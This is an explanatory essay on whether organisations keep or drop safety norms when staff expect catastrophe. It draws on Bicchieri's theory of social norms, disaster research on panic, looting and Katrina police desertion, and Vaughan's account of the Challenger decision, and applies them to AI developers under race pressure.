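# How organisations keep safety norms when their members believe a catastrophe is imminent

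## What safety norms are, and four kinds of threatening catastrophe

Organisations that do dangerous work depend on safety norms, which are rules meant to keep that work from causing serious harm. Some are written, such as the procedure for a reactor test. Others are habits that colleagues expect of one another, such as speaking up when a reading looks wrong. Sociologists, psychologists, engineers and historians have all asked what happens to rules of conduct when people believe that a disaster is close, and they have not agreed on an answer.

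The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now face the question in practice. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The joint text does not use the word "catastrophe", but some signatories went further in personal comments. One OpenAI researcher described a "deadly race" that nobody will leave unilaterally.

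These people work on the thing they fear. Their fear could make them careful, since someone who thinks a mistake could be catastrophic has every reason to run the extra test and to object when a colleague skips it. It could also make them less careful. If they think the danger is coming anyway, from a rival if not from their own firm, they may start to see safety review as optional, because a month spent on it lets somebody less scrupulous get ahead. Both arguments start from the same belief, and the same person could find both convincing.

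### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a social norm as a rule that people follow because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. In her workplace example, she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority, even if her own opinion about fair pay had not changed. Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm in this sense, because people do it whether or not they expect others to.

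Bicchieri gives the full definition in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm for a given type of situation if enough people in a population know that it exists and applies there, and prefer to follow it on condition that both expectations hold. Some people also need to believe that others may punish a breach with gossip, censure or ostracism. How many others count as "enough" varies from person to person, and each person's preference depends on whether she believes her own threshold has been reached, even if she is mistaken.

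The definition separates social norms from moral rules and formal rules. A moral rule need not depend on expectations, so a person may keep it even if everybody else has dropped it. A formal rule is codified and backed by formal penalties. Safety norms can be social, formal or both, and a formal rule may have little effect on behaviour without the matching expectations.

Bicchieri limits social norms to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, and her payoffs for it can be applied to safety work. Suppose two teams share a product, and each can do a full safety review or skip it. If both do the review, each gets 3. If both skip it, each gets 1. If only one skips it, that team gets 4 and the other gets 0. A team that cares only about its own payoff will skip the review whatever the other does,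 because skipping gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other team does the review, and 1 instead of 0 if the other team skips it. If both teams care only about their own payoffs, each ends up with 1.

A norm changes how people rank the outcomes. Someone who follows the norm prefers to do the review if she expects the other team to do it too, and to skip it if she expects them to skip it. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and people's expectations determine which one occurs. Bicchieri argues that when people stop expecting cooperation, they go back to playing the original game.

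This matters for the puzzle about AI staff because it means a safety norm can collapse when people conclude that others have stopped following it, even if everyone cares about safety as much as before. Bicchieri hypothesises that norms about private behaviour may last unusually long because nobody sees the breaches, and may then decay very quickly once the scale of the breaches becomes public. Much safety work is private in this way, since colleagues can see that a reviewer signed the form but can rarely see how closely she read the file.

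People can also stop following a norm without openly rejecting it. Norms apply to types of situation, and people can dispute which type they are in. A norm of revenge, for example, usually lapses when the killer can prove that the death was an accident. Someone who says "This is an emergency" may likewise accept the rule but deny that it applies to the present situation. Another way is to avoid the situations in which the norm applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. On that account, the Ik still recognised the norm of returning favours but had become skilled at avoiding such debts because they were hungry.

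These two conditions can be measured. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) asked participants about both expectations every day for four weeks to see whether a greater risk of shared loss strengthens a norm.

### Helping, honesty and safety rules

Danger may affect some norms differently from others. In a flood or a fire, for example, people can see both the person in need and others helping, which renews the expectation that they should help too. People may also help out of simple benevolence, with no norm involved. Bicchieri distinguishes the two motives because a benevolent person would rather lose out than take advantage of someone, while a person who merely follows a norm might not.

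Even habitual honesty can depend on expecting others to be honest. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful man whether he would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lied. He may realise, for the first time, that he would not. Inside an organisation, honesty matters mostly when people have bad news to pass on. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past industrial disasters, lists a culture of "no bad news" among the preconditions of catastrophe, along with permanent rush. An employee who sees that nobody else reports problems loses the empirical expectation that supported his own honesty.

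Safety rules differ from both because they take time, which is scarce when a disaster is approaching. They also seldom protect anyone in particular, and when they work, no accident happens. Evidence that strangers dig each other out of rubble is therefore weak evidence that engineers will finish a safety checklist when a deadline is close.

### Where the term "safety culture" came from

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that decide how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily choices. A group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in their report on a Vienna meeting to review that April's explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The term spread quickly, but in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) the same group conceded that there was still no consensus on what it meant. They defined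 it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

The group said that an operator's policy should make plain that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. It also said that there should be enough experienced staff to carry out safety duties without undue haste, and that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. The experts expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", so they added a long appendix of questions for self-examination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* later used a shorter formula, a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

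Both definitions come from people who were thinking of nuclear plants, where the obvious competing goal is to deliver electricity on schedule. They are harder to apply when people defend speed itself as a safety measure. If staff believe that a careless rival will cause a disaster unless their own organisation gets there first, those who want to hurry and those who want to wait can both say they are putting safety first, so that principle cannot settle their disagreement.

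### Four situations

The phrase "a catastrophe is imminent" covers at least four situations, and findings about one do not automatically apply to the others.

The most familiar kind is a disaster already under way. On 11 September 2001, before the second plane struck, people in the second tower of the World Trade Center could see and hear what was happening in the first. According to the National Research Council's *Facing Hazards and Disasters* (2006), groups of them talked it over with co-workers and family and decided to leave, although official announcements told them not to. Others put off leaving until they knew more. In such a disaster, people can see the danger and have minutes or hours to act, and the relevant rules concern how they treat one another and whom they obey.

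A short alert lasts days, and the disaster it warns of may never come. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off southern Japan led the country's weather agency to issue its first alert for a far larger earthquake along the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off the Pacific coast. The agency lifted the alert a week later. The Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline (2026) reported that people had stockpiled supplies and transport operators had changed their services. It also reported the Japanese government's latest estimate that the chance of a great earthquake in the week after such an alert is about 1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in an ordinary week.

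The same fault is also the example of a catastrophe expected over years. The Japanese government puts the probability of a great Nankai Trough earthquake within 30 years at 60 to over 90 per cent on one model and 20 to 50 per cent on another. *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*, a summary of official forecasts, gives the government's worst case as 298,000 deaths. Prompt evacuation would cut tsunami deaths from more than 200,000 to around 90,000, so preparation matters. But nobody can stay on alert for 30 years. People who live with this expectation carry on with work and family life, and put off precautions such as bolting a bookcase to the wall.

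The remaining situation is a catastrophe that the organisation itself may cause, as at Chernobyl. The night shift was to run a test at a reactor power of 700 megawatts. The operators could not get the power back up to that level, so they changed the plan on the spot and began at 200, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn and the reactor highly unstable. In 1986 the Soviet authorities put almost all the blame on the operators. The IAEA group revised that judgement in 1992, still criticising the operators' actions but giving more weight to the reactor's design, including rods that could briefly increase the reaction as they dropped into the core. Specialists had discovered that flaw at another plant in 1983, and nobody had corrected it. The group also noted that many of the requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in Soviet regulations without anyone enforcing them.

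Chernobyl shows how the threat of a reactor accident differs from the threat of an earthquake. Whether people follow their rules has no effect on whether an earthquake happens, but at a reactor the rules help prevent the disaster, and a crew that hurries can cause it. The Chernobyl operators did not think they were close to a catastrophe, however, so their case cannot show how fear affects whether people follow rules.

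Research is spread unevenly over the four kinds of catastrophe. *A systematic review of 20 years of crisis and disaster research* (Wolbers, Kuipers and Boin, 2021) classified 1,839 articles from four leading journals. Among the disaster studies, most work in the first decade was on the response phase, and recovery and preparedness received more attention later. Mitigation, which means reducing a danger in advance, received little attention throughout. The imbalance arises because researchers tend to do their fieldwork just after a disaster has struck. The National Research Council also calls emergency response the most-studied phase, and it counts reactions to warnings among the best-studied topics, so there is decent evidence on short alerts as well.

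Studies of long waiting are much rarer. One began after geologists noticed in 1976 that the ground near Palmdale, California, had risen, a possible precursor of an earthquake. The sociologists Ralph Turner, Joanne Nigg and Denise Heller Paz followed press coverage and public opinion from 1977 to 1979. According to the Los Angeles Times review of their book, *Waiting for Disaster* (1986), people tended to treat the forecasts as preliminary notices and assumed that a short-term warning would follow. The reviewer doubted whether anyone had really believed in the threat. If the finding is right, though, it suggests that people who expect a catastrophe within years may put off changing their conduct until they receive a more immediate warning, which may never come.

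AI companies belong in the last two situations. Many of their staff expect serious danger in the coming years, and they work for the organisations that may produce it. Kroll and colleagues agree that these organisations can cause harm, but they reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself or of risk from hypothetical future inventions. They look for danger in the incentives, hurry and poor communication of the organisations that build and deploy AI now. On either view the company is a possible source of the harm, so the large literature on how people behave in floods and earthquakes applies to it only indirectly.

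The first question, a factual one, is whether people in an organisation keep, tighten or drop their safety norms when they believe a catastrophe is near. The second is what they ought to do, and in particular whether a great enough danger could ever justify setting a safety rule aside.

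## The case that danger strengthens norms: findings from disasters

Sociologists who study disasters say that people in great danger keep most of their norms and follow some, above all the duty to help, more faithfully than usual. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the founders of the field, argued in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993) that people may even be more rational under such stress, because they consciously weigh choices they would normally make out of habit.

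### How the researchers worked

The US military funded the first systematic disaster studies, in the late 1940s and early 1950s, because it wanted to know how civilians would behave under attack. According to Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer's *Sociology of Disasters*, officials seemed to expect people to panic, turn aggressive or freeze. Researchers studied tornadoes, fires, plane crashes and chemical leaks as substitutes for an attack. They found nearly the opposite of what their sponsors expected, which makes the findings more credible. One of the researchers, Charles Fritz, came to see disasters as a realistic laboratory for testing how well a community holds together and recovers.

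Tierney (2009), in *Disaster Response*, describes how research teams waited on standby and left for the site when a disaster struck, or beforehand if there was enough warning of a hurricane. They watched the response, took notes and photographs, collected documents from the agencies involved, and talked informally to victims and emergency workers. They did longer interviews and surveys later, but as soon as possible because memories fade. To study crime, they compared police reports and arrests with everyday rates and asked residents whether anyone had robbed or attacked them. By 1993 the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli helped to found at Ohio State University in 1963, had carried out more than 535 field studies.

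### Panic, looting and helping

Sociologists define panic more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where almost any sign of fear counts. Tierney reserves the word for behaviour so individualistic that a group's bonds and norms break down and people stop considering anyone else's welfare. Running away from a tsunami is not panic in this sense, and neither is anxiously searching for news. This strict definition by itself makes panic rarer than newspapers suggest, but it is the right one for a question about norms because it picks out the cases in which norms fail.

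Mass panic is rare in disasters. *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) reports that officials have far more trouble getting people to leave than stopping a stampede. One of the two researchers had studied panic for twenty years and could think of only a handful of clear civilian cases involving more than three or four dozen people. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, at the time by far the largest evacuation in recent American history. Yet 35 per cent of residents stayed in their own homes and another 22 per cent stayed elsewhere in their communities, although most people had more than four days' warning. People who do flee usually take others with them. During a sudden flood threat in Denver in 1965, 92 per cent of family members left together.

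According to Quarantelli, people panic only when several conditions hold at once. They must face a very sudden and direct threat to life within a small space, believe that they can still escape by their own actions, and believe that nobody around them will help. A flood or an earthquake covers a wide area, so there is seldom a single exit to fight over, and the victims are usually among relatives and neighbours who can help.

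A burning nightclub comes much closer to meeting the conditions for panic. In the Beverly Hills nightclub fire of 1977, investigators found signs of brief panic in one room, where the fire had flashed over, but not in the others. When an Air France jet ran off a Toronto runway and caught fire in 2005, all 309 people on board got out in about three minutes, even though a burning aircraft also seems to meet the conditions. Tierney points out that they could not all have escaped that quickly if they had been fighting each other for the doors.

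Looting follows a similar pattern, with more serious exceptions. In *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (1994), Quarantelli reports that 70 to 90 per cent of people in a stricken area typically hear stories of looting, while researchers often cannot find a single case. Where looting does happen, the thieves are usually outsiders who take things of little value. Crime as a whole falls during the emergency. The drop extends across most kinds of crime, and surveys of residents do not reveal a surge in unreported victims, though some of the drop could reflect busy police officers ignoring minor offences. Quarantelli limits the claim to highly urbanised, industrialised countries.

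The best-known exception in his record is the Caribbean island of St Croix, where a large share of the population took part in looting after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. From St Croix and New Orleans, Tierney identifies conditions that make looting more likely. The destruction is so great that emergency services and government stop working. People run out of food and water, cannot leave, and do not know whether help is coming. The place was already very unequal, with high crime or a corrupt police force. Few disasters combine all these conditions, but they show that the hopeful findings depend partly on help arriving, or at least on people believing that it will.

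The evidence on helping is the strongest of the three. Quarantelli estimates that survivors typically carry out over 90 per cent of rescues before any organised team arrives. After a gas explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, residents were good at finding buried neighbours because they knew who lived in each house and where people would normally be at that time of day. More than 1.2 million people volunteered after the Kobe earthquake of 1995.

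Sociologists cite the evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 more often than any other case, because the danger was extreme and the victims were mostly office workers with no rescue training. *Strength of a City*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, describes a rapid and orderly evacuation that the evacuees largely started and managed themselves. Workers helped one another down the stairs at great risk, and there was almost no panic. Many had learned from the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, and their employers had planned and trained for another emergency. The city's emergency operations centre was in a neighbouring tower that staff had to abandon and that collapsed that afternoon, but the response continued without it.

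Preparation thus explains part of the good conduct. People who had practised leaving the building knew what their colleagues would do, and norms depend on such expectations. The same essay also reports that unity weakened within weeks. Once the immediate danger had passed, care and speed came into conflict again. Public safety workers and their families wanted to keep searching the rubble slowly and carefully for bodies, while city agencies wanted to clear the site faster to limit the economic damage.

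### How a new rule forms in an emergency

Disaster sociologists accept that people in danger break some ordinary rules, but claim that people usually replace the rules they drop. They call such a replacement an emergent norm, a rule of conduct that a group forms during a crisis when the usual rules no longer fit. The idea comes from Lewis Killian and Ralph Turner, the same Turner who studied how Californians responded to earthquake forecasts.

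On an ordinary day, people take their surroundings for granted and follow the usual rules without much thought. A disaster creates a problem that those rules do not cover, and people have to act quickly without being sure what to do. They look for cues in the smoke, in official warnings and in what others are doing. They talk, and somebody suggests a course of action or simply begins. If others join in or approve, the group has a shared idea of what is right in this situation. In Bicchieri's terms, its members have acquired new empirical and normative expectations. The groups who decided to leave the second tower went through this process in minutes.

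Quarantelli's example is a rescue. Suppose an earthquake has trapped someone in a locked building and no firefighter is in sight. On any other day, a neighbour who broke down the door would be committing an offence, and passers-by might call the police. After the earthquake, they help him break it down, and at the next building nobody needs to discuss whether to do the same. Breaking in is technically illegal, but Quarantelli found that the rescuers, the police, local officials and the public never see it as a crime.

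The new rule is also narrow, allowing people to break in to save a life but not to steal a television. Even on St Croix, where looting was widespread, Quarantelli could not find one authenticated case of people looting a private home or a school. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, sheriff's officers in Plaquemines Parish, near New Orleans, broke into shops for food, water and medicine, mostly for the 400 or so people in a shelter. The sheriff later asked the owners for forgiveness, which they gave, so he evidently thought the ordinary rule about property still partly applied.

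Quarantelli's second example is harder to reconcile with the idea that danger protects safety norms. He says that people who take the injured to hospital in their own cars may clearly break traffic regulations, and that nobody objects to this either. Traffic regulations are safety rules, and a driver who runs a red light to save a passenger puts other people at risk. The emergency makes this seem reasonable because the passenger is already hurt, while harm to a pedestrian is only possible. The theory therefore explains both how people stay considerate under threat and how they can set a safety rule aside without feeling that they have done anything wrong.

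Under this theory, the new norm could be a bad one. Tierney's conditions for looting include the emergence of norms that victims must fend for themselves. Colleagues who believe that a catastrophe is close could similarly come to agree that they can do without a long review. Each would see the others hurrying and take this as evidence that hurrying was now right.

### Officials who fear panic

If the public seldom panics, a good deal of harm may come from officials who think it will. According to Quarantelli and Dynes, an official who believes that a warning will cause a stampede sees the harm from the warning as certain and the harm from the hurricane as only possible. He therefore waits until the last minute to warn people, and they lose hours in which they could have left. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess later used the term "elite panic" for when people in authority fear panic,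 cause it or panic themselves.

Withholding information also tends to cause the confusion that officials wanted to prevent. People in danger look for news wherever they can get it, and Tierney notes that rumours spread when the authorities say nothing or contradict each other.

False beliefs about how the public was behaving did serious harm in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the US House of Representatives committee that investigated the response found that the mayor and the police chief had repeated rumours of rampant crime to the national media. Many of the reports, particularly those of violence in the Superdome, where thousands had taken shelter, appear to have had no basis. They frightened off truck and bus drivers and delayed relief. Peek and colleagues add that rescue work stalled because emergency workers were ordered to police the people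 they were supposed to be helping, and that people died as a result.

Police also shot at least ten people in the week after the storm, according to ProPublica's *How a New Orleans Police Detective Missed a Key Clue*. In one case a detective accepted the officers' account that they had fired in self-defence and hit a man in the shoulder, although the autopsy showed that the bullet had struck him in the back. The count does not show how many of these shootings came from an exaggerated fear of looters. Some of the disorder was real. The House committee confirmed looting, some of it for food and some of it plainly theft, and isolated violence among people who had waited days for buses. This is consistent with the argument about elite panic, because officials in New Orleans still acted on a picture much worse than the facts.

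The residents of a flooded street have little reason to hide bad news from one another, but managers in an organisation have a reason to withhold it if they expect their staff or the public to overreact. They can also think of their silence as responsible.

### Whether people stay at their posts

Most of the evidence so far is about the public. An organisation that does dangerous work depends on people whose duties can conflict with their wish to go home and look after their children. *Reporting for Duty* (Trainor and Barsky, 2011) reviewed the research on this conflict for emergency planners around Washington, DC, who had begun to wonder after Hurricane Katrina whether their own police officers and nurses would turn up in a disaster. The review covered more than 175 papers, reports and book chapters, the oldest from 1950.

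People often confuse role strain, role conflict and role abandonment. Role strain is difficulty in meeting the demands of one role, such as a paramedic's fear of infection. Role conflict is a clash between roles, such as those of paramedic and parent. Role abandonment is leaving one's post. Strain and conflict were common in every kind of disaster. Abandonment was rare in studies of what people actually did, and in the few documented cases it usually involved very few people and did little harm to the response.

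When surveys asked emergency workers what they would do in a disaster, between 20 and 68 per cent said that they would be unwilling or unable to work, depending on the survey and the threat. Trainor and Barsky compared such predictions with what happened in real events. In one survey, only 80.4 per cent of employees said that they would come to work in a snowstorm, and 48.4 per cent in an outbreak of SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003. But a fifth of staff are not normally absent when it snows, and hospital workers stayed away from SARS patients at a far lower rate than predicted. Trainor and Barsky think that the way surveys ask the question partly explains the gap. Respondents are told of a deadly threat in one sentence, whereas real threats develop slowly, while people are already at work among colleagues who rely on them.

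The literature Trainor and Barsky reviewed suggests that whether people stay at work depends at least as much on the organisation as on the type of disaster. People are more likely to stay if their employer has given them a clear sense of purpose and trained them in what it expects. It also helps if the group is close, managers are honest about the risks and the reasons for taking them, and someone is looking after the workers' families. They therefore advise employers to stop treating desertion as a character flaw.

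This is good evidence that a sense of duty survives danger, but it has two limits. First, the reviewers doubt that either kind of study can predict behaviour in an event that is unprecedented, uncertain, long and very deadly. Second, a safety norm can fail even when everyone turns up. People under strain may stay at their posts but underperform or leave parts of the job undone, and Trainor and Barsky list both among the usual responses.

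### New Orleans in 2005

The only notable exception Trainor and Barsky found was the New Orleans Police Department during Hurricane Katrina, which struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of the city. Nobody disputes that officers deserted, but the number is much less clear because the published figures count different things.

The first official list named 249 officers, about 15 per cent of the force. In HeraldNet's *Board to review cases of 249 New Orleans officers*, the deputy chief, Warren Riley, said some might have had good reasons for their absence, such as a missing child. In October, CBS News' *NOPD Fires 51 For Desertion* reported that the department had been unable to account for 240 of its 1,450 officers. It had just dismissed 51 people, of whom 45 were officers and six were civilian employees. Trainor and Barsky treat all 51 as officers and conclude that between 3 and 16 per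 cent of the force deserted, depending on which count is used.

Other figures fall inside or near that range. The House committee, which puts the force at 1,750 officers, cites early reports that up to 320 had resigned, lost their jobs or come under investigation. The mayor said that 133 had been dismissed or had resigned by mid-December, and that many early reports had not allowed for nearly 100 officers stranded by the flood, some of them on rooftops. Fox News' *New Orleans Fires 60 Police Officers* reports that disciplinary hearings were also under way for 228 officers who had left the city without permission in the days after the storm. They are hard to call deserters, because they then came back.

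The low figure therefore counts people whom the department never heard from again, and the high one includes people who needed rescuing themselves. Even on the highest count, more than four-fifths of the force did not desert, although every officer had to live in the city and most had suffered losses of their own. Riley said that some of the officers he dismissed had left before the hurricane arrived, so the expectation of disaster was enough to make them leave.

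Many New Orleans police officers deserted, but their colleagues still believed that everyone should obey the norm against desertion and still punished those who broke it. In Reuters' *New Orleans police fire 51 for desertion* (2005), the president of the police union said that he had no sympathy for those who had left, and that "deserter" was the worst thing one could call an officer. None of the dismissed officers had asked the union to fight for their jobs. The Dallas police rejected two former New Orleans officers because of the allegations.

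The city's fire and ambulance services seem to have done much better. Noble, White and Turoff (2014), in *Emergency Management Information System Support Rectifying First Responder Role Abandonment*, write that neither service reported any abandonment. Their evidence for the ambulance crews is a journal's account of a talk at which speakers announced, to great applause, that everyone had shown up for work, rather than an audit of attendance. Reuters does mention a New Orleans firefighter whom Dallas also turned down over an allegation of desertion. Still, nobody has reported anything in either service on the scale of the police absences.

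Part of the explanation may be that the New Orleans police force was already failing before the hurricane. The Conversation's *Hurricane Katrina and the New Orleans Police Department* reports that more than 500 officers came under investigation between 1995 and 1997 and that more than 100 lost their jobs. Noble and colleagues mention long-standing problems with leadership and keeping staff. Trainor and Barsky list low morale, poor training and too few officers.

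The two departments also prepared differently. The police department had written an elaborate hurricane plan in 2004 but never held exercises, and a reporter who was there found that few officers knew the plan existed. The department kept communications equipment and emergency generators on lower floors and lost them to the flood, along with most of its cars. Before the storm arrived, the fire department ordered the crews on duty to stay on, according to Fire Engineering's *New Orleans Fire Department Operations*. The Historic New Orleans Collection records that the fire department had stationed firefighters in places of last refuge and that some brought their own boats. The firefighters began rescues as soon as the levees broke and kept working in isolated groups when the radios failed.

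A firefighter in such a group was already at work when the disaster began, surrounded by colleagues who were staying and within sight of people who needed a boat. A police officer at home with his family, with no radio and no car, could see none of this and might reasonably have wondered whether he still had a department to report to. This difference fits Bicchieri's account of norms and expectations, but no researcher seems to have tested that account against the other explanations. Plaquemines Parish offers some support. Before the storm, its sheriff moved his vehicles to high ground, sent his records north and evacuated his prisoners. By his own account, his officers could start rescue work straight afterwards and had no serious trouble with crime.

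### What a long-expected catastrophe lacks

The large body of fieldwork behind the hopeful findings is biased. Peek and colleagues write that early funders' interests led researchers to study sudden events such as tornadoes more than slower ones such as famines and epidemics. They add that sociologists adopted a "good news" frame, partly to correct myths about panic, and that this hid some of the harm. Later studies found more violence against women after disasters, discrimination against minorities, and cases in which communities split instead of uniting. These findings suggest that solidarity depends on circumstances, and that the circumstances of a typical disaster are unusual, but they don't support the myths about panic.

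In a disaster, people can see the water or smell the smoke, and even then many carry on as normal for as long as they can. In a survey a month after Katrina, nearly half of those who had stayed behind said they had not believed the storm would be so bad. A catastrophe expected in some years' time has no such visible signs, and employees who look to their colleagues to judge how worried to be will see them working as usual.

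In a disaster, people also agree on what has happened and what has to be done. Sociologists call disasters "consensus crises" for this reason and contrast them with riots and wars. An emergent norm needs that agreement, which the neighbours at the locked door have because they all know that someone is inside. People who spend years expecting a catastrophe disagree about whether it will come, what form it will take and whether haste would prevent it or bring it on. If some of them declare an emergency and drop a rule, the others will see it as an ordinary breach.

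People in a disaster can also act at once and see the result, which is rarely possible with a safety check. The emergency is short too, and the solidarity that sociologists describe occurs mainly in the first hours and days. Quarantelli reports that during recovery, false damage claims and repair firms that do not do the work they were paid for can become widespread. The crowd in the Superdome grew restless, and in isolated cases violent, after officials had told them for several days that buses would come the next day. An organisation that expects a catastrophe within ten years would have to maintain its norms for hundreds of times as long.

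Finally, the danger in most disasters is external, so people cannot bring it on by breaking a rule. But they can make its effects worse by breaking rules in the years before, and the sociologists' own evidence shows that some do. When Quarantelli looked for antisocial behaviour connected with disasters, he found some of the most harmful long before the emergency, among contractors who ignored building codes and land-use rules. Their breaches can cause massive damage and loss of life when the disaster comes, though the same contractors may well be among the first to help with the rescue. Building codes are safety norms in the strict sense, and people break them even in places where everybody knows that an earthquake or a hurricane will come one day.

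## The case that urgency wears safety rules away

Many scholars of organisations think that safety rules usually fail gradually. People under pressure to deliver relax a rule a little, see no harm, and treat the relaxed version as the rule from then on. They rarely decide to abandon it. Contractors who ignore a building code, for example, seldom want anyone to die. They have a deadline and a budget, last year's building is still standing, and the earthquake has not come.

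The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept breaches of a safety standard because earlier breaches did no visible harm. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes working through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, an unusually full record of how an organisation came to accept a danger. Most of the documents survive in one place because a presidential commission had demanded them.

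### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the trouble to a 1977 test in which the metal parts of a joint moved apart under pressure instead of closing up. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center asked for a design change. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, did not think the movement would cause significant problems.

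The original design allowed for no damage to the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In February 1984 two rings came back burned, and this time Thiokol's engineers calculated that the gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted that some erosion might occur, now with an official figure for how much was tolerable, and approved the next flight.

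Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers first treated new damage as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Their analysis set a numerical standard, and once the shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the safe flights to the first shots in a game of Russian roulette. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned into the rings only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

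This was easier to see afterwards. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings looked less alarming at the time. Some were mixed, because a damaged ring might be followed by several clean flights, which seemed to show that a repair had worked. Others seemed to come from freak conditions. After soot got past the seals on a cold launch in January 1985, Thiokol noted that Florida had just had the worst temperature change in its history. By the time damage was frequent, engineers had come to see it as normal for the machine.

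In April 1985, hot gas burned 0.171 inches into a booster's sealing ring, although the latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. NASA responded with a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to justify stopping a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's flight didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

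Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody means to conceal it. At the lowest level of NASA's review, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts. By the top level, those arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Thiokol sent the Marshall managers an 18-page analysis of the cold launch, but headquarters received a single chart that left out temperature.

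Schedule and money also affected which problems got attention. NASA had promised Congress frequent, economical flights. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster with a failed parachute sank and was expensive to replace. The eroded rings had no serious economic consequences.

### The evening before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the launch site would be below freezing the next morning. The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Rubber hardens in the cold and takes longer to move into the gap it has to close.

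The Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the telephone conference that followed. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the joints had no temperature limit and that Thiokol wanted to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He said NASA might have to wait until April under such a limit.

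Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, could not quantify the danger, and he had been trying to get the relevant test data since October. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the others. The senior manager in the room asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

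Lund told the commission that in every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that its rocket was ready. That evening its engineers had instead tried to prove that it would fail, and could not. He said he had realised this only days later.

This reversal mattered so much because the evidence was too thin to show that the launch was either safe or dangerous, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. A rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead is most useful when the evidence is this thin, which is also when people in a hurry find the rule most annoying.

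The managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings and found no pattern. The full flight record was less ambiguous. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had ring damage, compared with all four launches at 63°F or below. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison before Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F.

### People who thought they were following the rules

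The commission thought that NASA had accepted growing risks because it had got away with them before. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion and expected to write about misconduct, but she changed her mind when she looked up the rules that the managers had supposedly broken. A waiver, which sounded to the commission like ignoring a constraint, was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk" had shocked Feynman, but Vaughan also found it on the charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

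Diane Vaughan concluded that conformity caused the Challenger disaster. Managers and engineers had followed procedure, and for years they had agreed with each other that the booster joints were safe enough to fly. Even the engineer Roger Boisjoly had accepted the risk until the evening before the launch. When Vaughan sent the participants her draft, only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, complaining that she made them sound like puppets. He was partly right, since he and his colleagues did resist, and the managers could have listened to them.

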